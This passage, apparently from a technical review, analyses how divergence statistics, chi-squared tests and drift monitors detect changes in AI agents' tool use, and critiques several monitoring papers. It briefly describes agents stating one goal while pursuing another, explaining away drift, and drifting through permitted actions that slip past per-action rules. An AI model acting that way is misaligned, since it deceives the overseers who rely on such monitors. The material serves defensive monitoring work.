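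The inequality also holds only if the same rule turns behaviour into log entries in both periods. That rule is part of the code that records events, so even a monitor that works with any model depends on that code. If an upgrade renamed the search tool, which accounts for half of the bank's baseline calls, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 0.347 nats, half its maximum, with no change in behaviour.

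MI9 includes a schema that sorts events into three groups. Cognitive events cover reasoning and changes in internal state, such as starting a plan, setting a goal or reading from memory. Action events are operations on the outside world, such as calling a tool or requesting authorisation. Coordination events involve other agents or people, such as creating a subagent or escalating a case to a human. Developers build agents with libraries called agent frameworks, and an adapter translates each framework's events into this schema.

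How much the adapter can translate depends on the framework. Wang and colleagues state that architectures which simply wrap a vendor's interface expose mainly action events, and their appendix lists what MI9 would capture from several common frameworks:

| Framework | Events captured |
|---|---|
| LangChain | tool calls, chain execution, limited cognitive events |
| AutoGen/AG2 | coordination between agents, messages |
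| CrewAI | delegation of tasks, interactions between roles |
| LangGraph | workflow transitions, decision points |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | function calls, handoffs between agents, model interactions |
| Custom framework | all behaviour relevant to governance |

The main text says LangChain supports comprehensive monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "limited cognitive events" in the appendix. An operator should assume the appendix is right until a test shows otherwise.

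A change of framework can therefore look like a change in the agent if the bank counts all events together. Suppose the baseline contains 1,000 tool calls and 500 planning events, and the new framework records no planning. D(P‖Q) is then ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. A separate distribution for tool calls avoids this. Tool calls are also the safest basis for a comparison across frameworks, because most frameworks record them.

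Wang and colleagues argue that most governance violations begin in cognitive events, and that some of these events go unseen when agents rely on opaque interfaces. Their tests support this only with simulated traces. The argument is plausible for changes of goal, since an agent's goal may change many steps before its first harmful action. However, cognitive events are harder to verify than actions.

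Entries recorded by the environment don't depend on what the agent reports about itself. The bank's database, for example, logs a deletion whatever the model writes about it. But a new model may describe its plans in different words while using the tools in the same way. An entry for a new goal may also rest entirely on the model's own text, and a model can announce one goal and pursue another. MI9 therefore checks declared changes of goal against behaviour and outside context before its drift detector adopts a new baseline. Otherwise, an agent could explain away any drift by declaring a new goal.

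The agent framework's records can also be incomplete. If the bank lets its agent run scripts and one script deletes 1,000 customer records, the framework logs one call to the script tool, while the database logs 1,000 deletions. Wang, writing about OpenTelemetry's conventions, notes the same limitation for gateways, the servers through which some companies route their traffic to models. A gateway records only what passes through it, so local tools and calls that bypass it need their own instrumentation. For actions that matter as much as deletions, the bank should take its counts from the database itself.

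The record may come from the model's vendor. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its Claude platform in OpenTelemetry format. This saves developers work, but a bank that relied on it alone would lose its source of records if it changed vendors.

### The state of OpenTelemetry's agent conventions

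OpenTelemetry's shared naming conventions should eventually make logs from different frameworks easier to compare. According to Wang, they now cover creating an agent, invoking it, planning, running a workflow and executing a tool. Wang adds that they do not reveal a model's private reasoning, and that events appear only if the framework emits them. The conventions still had the status "Development" on 21 August 2026.

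The names have changed often. A version history by the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative-AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider. Version 1.41 required the label for a tool call to include the tool's name, and it split the agent-invocation event into one for agents called as a remote service and one for agents that run inside the same program. If the bank's earlier software had labelled every tool call with only "execute_tool", adopting the new rule would replace that one category with five.

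To limit the disruption, OpenTelemetry's transition rule says that instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names by default, and operators who want the newest ones have to change a setting. Two agents in the same company can therefore log the same action under different names. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) includes normalising these schemas (translating them into a single form) as a step in collecting telemetry. The bank should record the version of the conventions with its baseline and translate old labels before counting.

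Even with common names, each framework still has to be instrumented separately. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes how developers find where in the framework's code to attach the recording, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. This takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and the project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it under engineers' review.

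### Why 0.1 nats means different things for different agents

Even perfect instrumentation would not give the divergence a common scale. All three changes below produce about 0.1 nats.

| Change from baseline to window | Share of calls that moved | D(P‖Q) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions go from 50/50 to 72/28 | 22% | 0.100 |
| A rare action rises from 1% to 8% | 7% | 0.099 |
| A new action makes up 0.47%, with a floor of 10⁻¹² | 0.47% | 0.100 |

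The agent in the first row has changed a large part of its routine, while the one in the last row has changed almost nothing, although its new action might be the most serious of the three. The categories also matter, because a log that divides actions into 50 types can record more kinds of change than one that distinguishes only looking from acting.

The unit of counting can make an even larger difference. Suppose an agent has two kinds of job: a balance enquiry that takes one search, and a data migration that takes 100 writes. If migrations rise from 0.1% to 1% of jobs, the divergence counted by job is 0.014 nats. Writes rise from 9% to 50% of calls, so the divergence counted by call is 0.559 nats, about 40 times as much. Long jobs count for more when the operator pools the calls, so a divergence per call can exceed the full divergence per job. The lower limit from the data-processing inequality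 therefore applies only when both divergences use the same unit.

The conversion is simpler for independent events because the divergences add up, as van Erven and Harremoës show. A change of 0.1 nats per call is then 0.5 nats for a job of five calls. A published value is hard to interpret without its unit or its direction.

Two values of 0.1 nats do share an upper limit on how many events moved. Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës also cover, limits the sum of the absolute differences between the shares to √(2D(P‖Q)), which is 0.447 at 0.1 nats. Every event that leaves one category enters another, so the sum counts each move twice, and at most 22% of events can have moved. The first row of the table almost reaches this limit. The inequality gives no minimum, however, so the bank can't rank its agents by their divergences. It can compare each agent with its own past values,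 provided that the categories, the unit, the smoothing and the instrumentation have not changed.

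## What statistical theory says about chance and thresholds

An agent that deletes a record in 1% of its calls over the long run may delete three in one stretch of 500 calls and seven in the next, so two samples usually diverge even when behaviour has not changed. The chance level is the divergence expected from sampling alone. The operator needs to know it to interpret a value such as the bank's 0.0376 nats.

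### The chance level

Sampling errors do not cancel out in a KL divergence, because the total can never be negative. A share that happens to be too high raises the divergence, and so does one that happens to be too low. When the two sets of shares are close, the divergence is approximately a sum of squared differences:

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

Suppose the baseline has n calls and the window has m, all independent and all drawn from the same true shares. If the true share of a category is s, the squared difference between its two observed shares averages s(1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by s leaves (1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). The true shares add up to 1, so over r categories the values of 1 − s add up to r − 1. The average divergence is therefore

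chance level ≈ (r − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m).

With five tools, a baseline of 1,000 calls and a window of 500, the chance level is 0.006 nats. The bank observed 0.0376 nats, about six times as much. With a window of only 50 calls, the chance level is 0.042 nats, so an unchanged agent would on average exceed the bank's figure.

The formula depends on the number of categories but not on how common each action is. If the bank split its five tools into 50 categories, the chance level for a 500-call window would rise from 0.006 to 0.074 nats.

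### The chi-squared test

An average alone doesn't show how far above it chance can go. In large samples the errors in the shares are approximately normal, so the divergence behaves like a sum of squared normal variables. Statisticians call the distribution of such a sum chi-squared, and its number of independent terms the degrees of freedom. Here there are r − 1, because the last share follows from the others. When behaviour has not changed,

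2nm/(n + m) × D(P‖Q)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom.

For the bank, the multiplier is 2 × 1,000 × 500 / 1,500, or 667, and the result is 25.1. With four degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a result above 9.5 in 5% of comparisons and above 13.3 in 1%. It would produce a result of 25.1 or more in about one comparison in 20,000. If the calls are independent, the bank can rule out sampling variation as the explanation.

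Suppose the window had only 50 calls with the same shares: 20 searches, 15 reads, 10 writes, 4 messages and 1 deletion. The divergence is still 0.0376, but the test statistic is 3.6, and an unchanged agent would reach that value 47% of the time. The limits in nats for the bank's baseline of 1,000 calls are as follows.

| Calls in the window | Chance level | Exceeded by chance in 5% of windows | Exceeded by chance in 1% of windows |
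|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 5,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0057 | 0.0080 |

Lengthening the window lowers the chance level by less and less. The baseline has its own sampling error, which keeps the chance level above 0.002 nats however long the window is.

A closely related test, the G-test, compares both samples with their pooled shares instead of comparing one with the other. If R stands for the shares in the two logs combined,

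G = 2n D(Q‖R) + 2m D(P‖R).

G follows the same chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed. It also needs no smoothing, because every category that occurs in either log has a positive pooled share. If the bank's agent made five exports in a window of 500 calls and none in the baseline, they would add 11.0 to G, and the operator would not have to choose a floor. (Counts this small strain the chi-squared approximation.)

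The related measures have their own multipliers, and all of them give similar results for the bank.

| Measure | Test statistic | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| D(P‖Q) | 2nm/(n + m) × D(P‖Q) | 25.1 |
| PSI | nm/(n + m) × PSI | 23.8 |
| JS divergence | 8nm/(n + m) × JS | 23.5 |
| G | G | 24.0 |

For small changes, the choice of measure has little effect on whether the bank gets an alarm, while the number of calls matters far more.

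### The 0.10 and 0.25 cut-offs

Users of the population stability index usually skip this calculation and compare the index with two fixed thresholds. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both to E. M. Lewis's 1994 introduction to credit scoring. In Lewis's example, a lender needs to do nothing below 0.10, should investigate between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild its scoring model above 0.25. These thresholds don't depend on the sample size or the number of categories.

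The cut-offs now also appear in general software. Alibaba Cloud's *Population Stability Index* describes a change as insignificant below 0.1 and as requiring attention above 0.25. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses 0.1 and 0.2 instead, and says that the index tends to rise with the sample size. However, the chance formula implies that, for a fixed set of categories, the index tends to fall as the sample size increases.

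Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that users applied these benchmarks without knowing how often they raised false alarms or missed real changes. Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, who supervised that thesis, went on to derive limits from the chi-squared distribution. Ba reproduces their 5% limits for ten categories:

| Observations in each sample | PSI exceeded by chance in 5% of comparisons |
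|---|---|
| 100 | 0.338 |
| 200 | 0.169 |
| 400 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 |

With 100 observations in each sample, an index of 0.30 would trigger action under the industry rule, although it is within the range expected from chance alone. With 1,000 observations in each, an index of 0.05 would count as little change, although chance rarely produces a value that large. The 0.10 cut-off matches a 5% test only when each sample has about 340 observations.

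Potgieter and colleagues measured false alarms by simulation, using a million datasets for each setting and a baseline of equally likely categories whose shares they treated as known. With 50 observations from an unchanged population, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of runs with ten categories and 2% with five. When they introduced a real shift with a true index of 0.1, the measured index reached 0.25 in 55% of runs with samples of 50 in ten categories, but in only 0.03% with samples of 500.

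The paper presents that last figure as a failure of the rule to react in large samples. This criticism is only partly fair, because a true index of 0.1 is well below 0.25 and a large sample measures it more accurately. The false alarms in small samples are a more serious problem. A portfolio of 50 borrowers in the paper's bank data shows how unstable the index can be. Its five risk categories held 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 borrowers, against 10 each in the reference, and the index was 0.227. At the next reading, the first category had one borrower fewer and the second had one more. The index rose to 0.310, above the threshold for rebuilding the model.

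The invented bank's index of 0.071, by contrast, counts as little change, even though messages and deletions both doubled and chance variation in sampling would almost never produce such a difference.

### Ba's framework and its worked example

Ba combines these tests in a procedure for monitoring AI systems. The procedure uses the G-test to decide whether a change has occurred, then reports the divergence with a confidence interval and lists each category's contribution. The theory assumes a fixed list of categories that all have positive probability, independent observations within each sample, and two samples that are independent of each other. It also assumes large samples, so Ba advises an exact or simulated test when any expected count is below five.

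In the banking-chatbot example, each week has 5,000 messages, and the divergence with the earlier week first is 0.0180 nats. The chance level for those sample sizes is 0.0008 nats. G is about 90, far above the 5% limit of 9.5, while the population stability index is only 0.036. The 95% confidence interval from Ba is 0.0107 to 0.0253 nats, so the change is clearly real, and its size is known to within about 40%.

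For the invented bank, the same method gives the squared standard error of D(P‖Q) as the variance of ln(P/Q) over the window's calls, divided by m, plus the variance of P/Q over the baseline's calls, divided by n. With variances of 0.083 and 0.087, the standard error is 0.016 and the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.069 nats. The bank can be confident that its agent's tool use changed, but the largest plausible change is more than ten times the smallest. The estimate is also slightly too high on average because chance adds to it. Subtracting the chance level of 0.006 leaves about 0.032 nats.

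This interval is unsuitable for deciding whether anything changed, because it relies on the normal distribution, which fits the divergence poorly near zero, its lowest possible value. Ba therefore uses the G-test for that decision.

Ba also offers a scale for the size of a change: negligible below 0.01 nats, small up to 0.05, moderate up to 0.10, noticeable up to 0.20 and large above that. Ba criticises the 0.10 and 0.25 cut-offs for lacking a theoretical basis, but the preprint's own bands are also rules of thumb without one. The bank's result would count as small on this scale, and so would the average result of an unchanged agent with a 50-call window.

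The category terms need care too. Ba splits G into one term per category, and states that a positive term means the category has grown and a negative one that it has shrunk. When both samples are estimated from counts, however, no term can be negative. Each term combines the category's two observed counts, a and b, with the two counts expected from the pooled shares, c and d:

a ln(a/c) + b ln(b/d) ≥ (a + b) ln( (a + b)/(c + d) ) = 0.

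The first step is the log-sum inequality, a standard result. The right-hand side is zero because the observed and expected counts have the same total. For the invented bank, messages doubled and their term is 4.7. Searches fell from half of calls to two-fifths, but their term is also positive, at 3.7. In the chatbot example, transfers, billing and other requests all fell, and all three have positive terms. Negative terms appear only when the operator treats the baseline shares as exactly known. The terms are still useful for ranking the categories, but the operator has to compare the shares to find the direction of each change.

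### How many calls a test needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a change of a given size. An operator can use it to choose a window length in advance, and to judge whether the absence of an alarm is good evidence that the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Ba recommends disregarding a result of "no change" if the power was below 80% for the smallest change that matters in practice.

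Ba's sample-size rule is based on the width of the confidence interval and gives the number of messages needed to check whether the interval excludes zero. For the chatbot, with a baseline of 5,000 messages, detecting a change of 0.015 nats with 90% power at the 5% level would take 2,418 messages a week under this rule. The G-test that the preprint recommends for the decision is more sensitive. With five categories, it reaches 90% power when 2nm/(n + m) × D is about 15.4, which takes only about 570 messages, so a team that followed the published rule would wait about four times as long as necessary.

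For the invented bank, with its baseline of 1,000 calls, the G-test has 90% power to detect:

- a change of 0.0376 nats with a window of about 260 calls
- a change of 0.01 nats with a window of about 3,350 calls
- a change of 0.005 nats with no window at all.

In the last case, the baseline's sampling error is too large for any window to reach 90% power unless the bank records more than 1,540 baseline calls. Ba's rule also requires a minimum baseline size, whatever the window, and the preprint advises enlarging the baseline first.

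### What Ba's simulations support

Ba checked the theory on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples for each setting. With five categories and a 5% significance level, the G-test raised false alarms in 5.8% of runs with 100 observations in each sample and 5.1% of runs with 500, which is close enough to 5% for practical use.

Some formulas for the population stability index assume the baseline is known exactly and multiply the index by m alone. In the same simulations, when the baseline was instead a sample of the same size as the window, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them about 32% of the time, which agrees with the theoretical rate of 31.5%. For the invented bank, whose baseline is twice as long as its window, the rate would be about 18%. With a baseline half as long as the window, it would be 53%, although the preprint gives 18% for that case as well.

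The second pitfall is treating D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) as uncorrelated when calculating a confidence interval for their average, which is half the population stability index. The two estimates rise and fall together from sample to sample, so ignoring their correlation gives about half the correct variance for small changes, and an interval that is too narrow. The preprint's mathematics is right, but its simulated rates are doubtful. For a real change of 0.005 nats with 5,000 observations in each sample, Ba reports that the correct test detects the change 5% of the time, while the preprint's own power formula gives about 70%.

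The preprint contains other numerical errors. For a change of 0.02 nats with 1,000 observations in each sample, the table gives the G-test a power of 69%, but the theory gives about 96%. In a worked example on prompts to a language model, Ba reports a KL divergence of 0.0284 nats and a population stability index of 0.061, and argues that the industry rule would miss the change. From the counts given, the correct values are 0.097 and 0.201. An index of 0.201 falls in the band for a moderate change, so the rule would have prompted an investigation. The general formulas are sound, since most are standard results, but an operator should recalculate the preprint's figures before using them for planning.

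### Calls in the same session are not independent

All of these tests assume that each call is an independent draw from the same distribution. Calls in an agent's log are far from independent because they come in sessions. A customer who wants to correct a dozen records produces a dozen writes, which give the operator less information than a dozen writes from different customers would.

Statisticians often describe the loss with the design effect. If each session has k calls and the correlation between calls in the same session is ρ, the sampling variance rises by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten calls per session and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the bank's 500 calls carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. Dividing the test statistic by the same factor, as the correlation requires, reduces it from 25.1 to 9.0, which is below the 5% limit of 9.5. A result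 that would occur by chance about once in 20,000 times if calls were independent is therefore not significant at the 5% level once this modest correlation is included.

Dependence between actions can also make the divergence smaller than chi-squared theory predicts. If every job consists of one search, one read and one write, the share of each action never varies, and the divergence of an unchanged agent is always zero. The chi-squared threshold would then be much too high, and the test could miss a real change. The operator therefore can't correct for dependence just by raising the threshold, and has to estimate the size and direction of the effect from the log.

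One way to measure it is to resample whole sessions from a period of normal operation:

1. Divide the baseline log into sessions.
2. Draw sessions at random, with replacement, to build an artificial baseline and an artificial window with as many sessions as the real ones.
3. Compute the divergence between them with the usual categories and smoothing.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the value that only 1% of the results exceed as the threshold.

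Both artificial samples come from the same period, so any divergence between them is due to chance. Keeping each session whole preserves the links between its calls. The threshold also reflects the smoothing rule and the rare categories, which the chi-squared formula does not account for.

Resampling needs a large number of baseline sessions, since a baseline of 20 can only yield different combinations of the same 20. It also assumes that the sessions are independent. If a faulty search tool affects every session on a given day, the operator should resample whole days, which requires a baseline of many weeks. Resampling also can't account for a month-end rush if the baseline didn't include one.

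Potgieter and colleagues mention a related difficulty in banking, where the population a model was built on and the current one may overlap, or one may develop from the other. So they treat the reference shares as fixed and known. This simplifies the mathematics, but with a baseline as short as the bank's, it brings back the extra false alarms that Ba measured.

### Rare actions

The chi-squared approximation is least reliable for the actions operators worry about most, such as deletions, because their expected counts are low. In the bank's 500-call window, the pooled shares give an expected count of 6.7 deletions, just above the usual minimum of five. In a 50-call window with one deletion, the expected count is 0.5.

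Potgieter and colleagues tested the approximation with five equally likely categories and samples of 20 to 1,000. In the smallest samples, the scaled population stability index had a mean up to 8% too high and a variance up to 30% away from the theoretical value. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which adds up squared differences without taking logarithms, had a stable mean at every sample size and a stable variance from 50 observations. Pearson's statistic is therefore the safer choice for short windows, although equally likely categories are an easier case than a distribution in which one tool accounts for 1% of calls.

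Merging rare actions into one category would satisfy the minimum but could hide a rise in deletions, so an important rare action is better tested separately with an exact method. Suppose a 50-call window contains three deletions and the baseline's 1,000 calls contain ten. If those 13 deletions were scattered at random over all 1,050 calls, at least three would land in the window about 2% of the time. The bank therefore has reason to look at the three deletions, whatever the overall divergence. This calculation also assumes that calls are independent, so if all three deletions come from one customer's request, the bank should count sessions with a deletion instead.

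### Repeated checks

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one comparison. Ba points out that an operator who runs it every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weekly tests are independent. With hourly windows, an unchanged agent would set off about 88 alarms a year even at a 1% rate.

The operator can set the limit from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. Allowing one a year with hourly windows means a rate of 1 in 8,760 per window. With four degrees of freedom, this raises the limit from 13.3 to 23.2, or 0.035 nats for a 500-call window. The bank's 0.0376 would still just exceed it if calls were independent. But limits this far into the tail depend heavily on the chi-squared approximation, and estimating them by resampling would take tens of thousands of repetitions.

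Overlapping windows make alarms harder to count. If a monitor recomputes the divergence over the last 500 calls after every call, consecutive windows share 499 calls, so one unusual burst of activity can keep an alarm on for hundreds of calls. An operator should count that as one alarm. All the windows also share the same baseline, so if it happened to contain too few deletions, the divergence would be a little too high in every later window, and false alarms would come in clusters.

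Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for limiting the share of alarms that are false when the bank monitors many agents or many kinds of event at once. Each test produces a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme. The operator sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/K, and raises an alarm for that test and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the alarms will be false.

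The simpler Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only for p-values up to 0.05/K, where K is the number of tests. It limits the chance of any false alarm, so it misses more real changes than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In Ba's example of 50 tests, Benjamini–Hochberg raises six alarms. The preprint says Bonferroni would raise only one, but five of the listed p-values are below its limit of 0.001, so it would raise five, one fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg.

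Stricter limits make slow drift harder to detect. Ba suggests using a cumulative sum for gradual changes but does not develop one. The bank's test statistic averages 4 when nothing has changed, and a slight drift might raise that average to 7, still far below the 1% limit of 13.3. To detect such a drift, the monitor could subtract 5.5 from each window's statistic and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The total would tend to fall back to zero until the drift began, then climb by about 1.5 per window until it reached a limit. The operator could set that limit by running the same calculation on resampled normal sessions.

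### Detectable changes and important changes

With enough calls, almost any difference becomes statistically detectable. If the bank had a million calls in each period, the 1% limit would be 0.000013 nats. A shift of 0.3 percentage points from reads to searches would exceed that limit, even though it would be too small to matter to the bank.

Potgieter and colleagues try to build practical importance into the test. Their method tests whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance the user sets beforehand, rather than whether the population has changed at all. They calculate how large Pearson's statistic could plausibly get if every share stayed within the tolerance. The result is green if the evidence points to a shift within the tolerance, amber if it points to one somewhat beyond it, and red if it points to one beyond a chosen multiple of it.

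The idea is good, but the tolerance they recommend doesn't achieve it. They set it at a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples, the tolerance is 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers and 0.15 points for 10,000. One portfolio of 10,000 borrowers gets a red result although every category has between 4.4% and 5.7% of borrowers, compared with 5% in the reference. Whether a shift that small matters to the lender depends on its business, not on the sample size. A tolerance fixed in percentage points would fit the paper's stated aim better.

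Even a fixed tolerance is awkward for an agent's log, because the same number applies to every category. The method also requires both the tolerance and the chosen multiple of it to be no larger than the smallest reference share. Deletions make up 1% of the bank's baseline, so the bank could not allow searches to vary by more than one percentage point, although a much larger change in searches might be harmless. A separate tolerance for each action would be more useful. Potgieter and colleagues mention, as future work, a related extension in which the tolerance reflects the cost of each category.

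An important change can also be impossible to detect. Suppose deletions double from 1% to 2% of calls and the other tools keep their proportions. The divergence is 0.0039 nats, and in a 500-call window the test statistic is 2.6, less than an unchanged agent produces on average. It is also below 3.8, the 5% limit for a two-category test of deletions against all other calls. With a baseline of 1,000 calls, no window is long enough to detect this doubling with 90% power, because ten deletions are too few to establish the normal rate. With 10,000 baseline calls, a window of about 1,550 would be enough. At 500 calls a day, the bank would learn of the change after three days and about 31 deletions, roughly twice the normal number.

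## What simulations of drifting agents have found

An operator can use statistical theory to judge whether an agent's behaviour has changed by more than chance, but not whether the change will lead to failed tasks or harm. Several research groups have used simulations to study this second question. Researchers who build a simulation know when and how the behaviour changed, so they can count missed changes and false alarms, which is rarely possible with a real log. But they also decide how the simulated agent drifts, so some results only restate that decision.

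### Drift and task success

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated 847 multi-agent workflows: 412 in enterprise automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. The simulated agents imitate systems built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models released in 2023 and 2024. Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline and compares later behaviour with it in rolling windows of 50 interactions.

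The monitor scores each window on an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means perfect stability. The index is a weighted average of twelve metrics, including output similarity, agreement between agents, response length and how often people have to step in. Three of the metrics measure tool use. A chi-squared statistic compares how often the agents choose each tool, an edit distance compares the order of calls, and a KL divergence compares the parameter values passed to each tool. The monitor reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

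KL divergence has a weight of one-twelfth in the index, so even its worst possible value lowers the index by only 0.083 and can't bring a perfect score below 0.75 by itself. Rath doesn't explain how a divergence with no upper limit becomes a score between 0 and 1, and doesn't report results for the KL metric separately.

In the main result, systems with an index above 0.85 completed 87.3% of their tasks. Those with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6%, which is 36.7 percentage points (42%) lower.

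This comparison is weaker evidence about drift than it seems, because Rath sorted the systems by the index itself, leaving out those in between, and the index partly measures failure. People intervened three times as often per task in the low-scoring group, but the rate of human intervention is one of the index's twelve metrics. Conflicts between agents were almost six times as common in that group, but agreement between agents is another of the metrics. A workflow that goes badly for any reason will tend to have a low index, whether or not its pattern of tool calls has changed.

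The great majority of long workflows in the simulation also seem to drift. Rath analysed 342 cases in which the index stayed below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. The index needs a window of 50 interactions, so only workflows with at least 150 interactions could include such a case. The median workflow had 127, so no more than half of the 847 workflows were long enough. If the 342 cases come from those workflows, at least four in five of the long ones drifted. Rath doesn't publish the rule that makes the agents drift, so readers cannot tell what produced this rate.

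The short baseline is also a problem. Suppose a tool parameter has ten possible values and the agent makes one call per interaction. With 20 calls in the baseline and 50 in the window, the chance formula gives 4.5 × (1/20 + 1/50), or about 0.3 nats, for an agent that hasn't changed, which is eight times the divergence of the invented bank's window. If five tools share the calls equally, each has only four calls in the baseline and ten in the window, and the formula gives about 1.6 nats.

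With so few calls, the formula is only a rough guide. If the ten values are equally common, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them never occurs in the first 20 calls, in which case the divergence depends on the smoothing rule, which Rath doesn't state. Rath defines detectable drift as an index below 0.85 and reports a median onset of 73 interactions. In a quarter of the cases, drift was detected by interaction 52, just after the first full window closed, and detections that early could easily be sampling noise.

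Rath also tested three remedies: summarising old context, sending work to the more stable agents, and adding examples from the baseline period to the prompt. Together they prevented 81.5% of the fall in the index seen in untreated systems, a measure labelled "drift reduction". Rath's conclusion describes similar figures as a reduction in errors, but the results table for the remedies reports only the index. Adding baseline examples to a prompt should make an agent's output look more like the baseline, and so raise the index, even if its decisions are no better.

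Marín and Chaudhary state that they and Rath independently chose KL divergence to detect drift in tool usage, and that this validates the approach of their monitor, RiskGate. This is mistaken, because Rath tests tool selection with chi-squared and applies KL only to parameter values, while RiskGate applies KL to tool names combined with customer tiers. Marín and Chaudhary also cite the 81.5% figure as evidence that agent degradation has been observed empirically, although the figure comes from a simulation.

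The RiskGate paper explicitly attributes the figures to Rath. Its own results, none of them measured, are a design, two worked examples and a comparison of RiskGate's mechanisms with eleven agent failures that Shapira and colleagues recorded in a two-week exercise. The paper rates RiskGate's coverage as high for two failures, partial for eight and low for one.

In that design, KL divergence is one of three parts of an estimate of hidden risk, along with unequal treatment of customer groups and harmful sequences of individually acceptable actions. RiskGate blocks an action when the divergence exceeds its threshold. The remaining margin, (threshold − KL)/threshold, makes up half of an overall health score.

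Marín and Chaudhary expect a lower threshold to block more actions, which would bring the recorded distribution back towards the baseline and reduce the divergence. A simulation could usefully examine this feedback loop. If the log counts only completed actions, the monitor would appear to have corrected the agent when it had only kept the blocked actions out of the data it measures.

### Drift made only of permitted actions

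*From Admission to Invariants* contains a theorem that an agent's drift can grow without breaking any rule that judges each action separately, such as a list of forbidden tools. The argument starts with two logs that contain only permitted actions, one that matches the agent's normal mix of actions and one that doesn't. Blending the second log into the first in small steps raises the divergence from the normal mix at each step but never introduces a forbidden action.

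For the invented bank, the second log could consist entirely of deletions, each of which the rules allow.

| Share of the deletion log in the blend | Deletions as a share of calls | D(P‖Q) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.61 |

The published proof relies on continuity, which does not rule out dips in the divergence. The conclusion still holds because KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence are both convex, so they can only rise along a straight blend that starts at zero divergence. The paper's claim that drift can grow "arbitrarily" is too strong, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence it uses has a maximum.

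The theorem depends on an assumption about rules that not every practical enforcement system satisfies, although the paper states that they all do. RiskGate has a rule that adds up transfers to one destination, and MI9, Barclays' governance framework, can limit how often an agent uses a sequence of tools. A cap of 20 deletions a day would stop the bank's drift early without anyone computing a divergence. The theorem is a sound reason to count actions over time, but a divergence is only one way to use the counts.

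In the accompanying 300-step simulation, the drift begins at step 50. The probability that the agent uses a safe tool falls steadily from 75% to 15%, while the probability rises from 20% to 75% for a borderline tool and from 5% to 10% for a risky one. The simulation recorded no rule violations, but none were possible because the two forbidden tools are not among the six that the agent can use.

The monitor's score combines Jensen–Shannon divergence from the baseline tool shares (weight 0.40), the average risk rating of the tools used (0.35), and the depth of delegation, meaning how many agents a task has passed through (0.25). The score reached its threshold of 0.20 at step 256. In a second scenario, the depth of delegation rose from 1 to 5 and the score crossed the threshold at step 130. This was the fastest detection in the simulation, and divergence contributed almost nothing to it because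 the tool shares stayed near the baseline.

The average-risk term also keeps the score above zero when nothing has changed, because the monitor adds the average risk itself rather than its change since the baseline. The baseline mix alone contributes about 0.08. Over the first 50 steps, before any drift, the score was 0.154, three-quarters of the threshold. After the drift, it was 0.217.

The reported "JS divergence" values, 0.150 for the baseline segment and 0.243 for the final 50 steps, may be square roots of the divergence, which some common software routines return. Two samples of 50 from an unchanged agent with six tools should differ by about 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits. The baseline value of 0.150 is several times higher than this, but its square, 0.0225, is close to the chance level.

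The tool shares printed for the last 50 steps imply an average risk of 0.448, but the paper gives 0.347 for this final segment, which is about the average for the whole 300-step run. The monitor apparently averaged old behaviour with new, which would explain why it reacted so late. A G-test comparing only the latest 50 steps with the first 50 would more often than not have passed its 5% limit by about step 200. In the paper's extended run of 1,000 steps, the same score did not reach the threshold until step 794.

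Two further experiments use real agent software but no language model to choose the actions. In one, a webhook workflow received a trace of 50 normal steps followed by 200 drifting ones, and nine steps after the drift began its score passed 0.30. In the other, a program built with the LangGraph framework picked tools at random from probabilities that shifted as in the simulation. Over six random seeds, its score passed 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the drift began. These experiments confirm that the monitor can run inside ordinary agent software, but they don't add evidence about drift in an agent that uses a language model to choose its actions.

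*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion about separate checks in a different way. In its simulation, 200 automated credit components assessed two groups of applicants with equal creditworthiness. One group had short credit histories, so the components' estimates for it were less certain. Each component treated applicants with the same estimate alike and passed its own fairness check every time, yet the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

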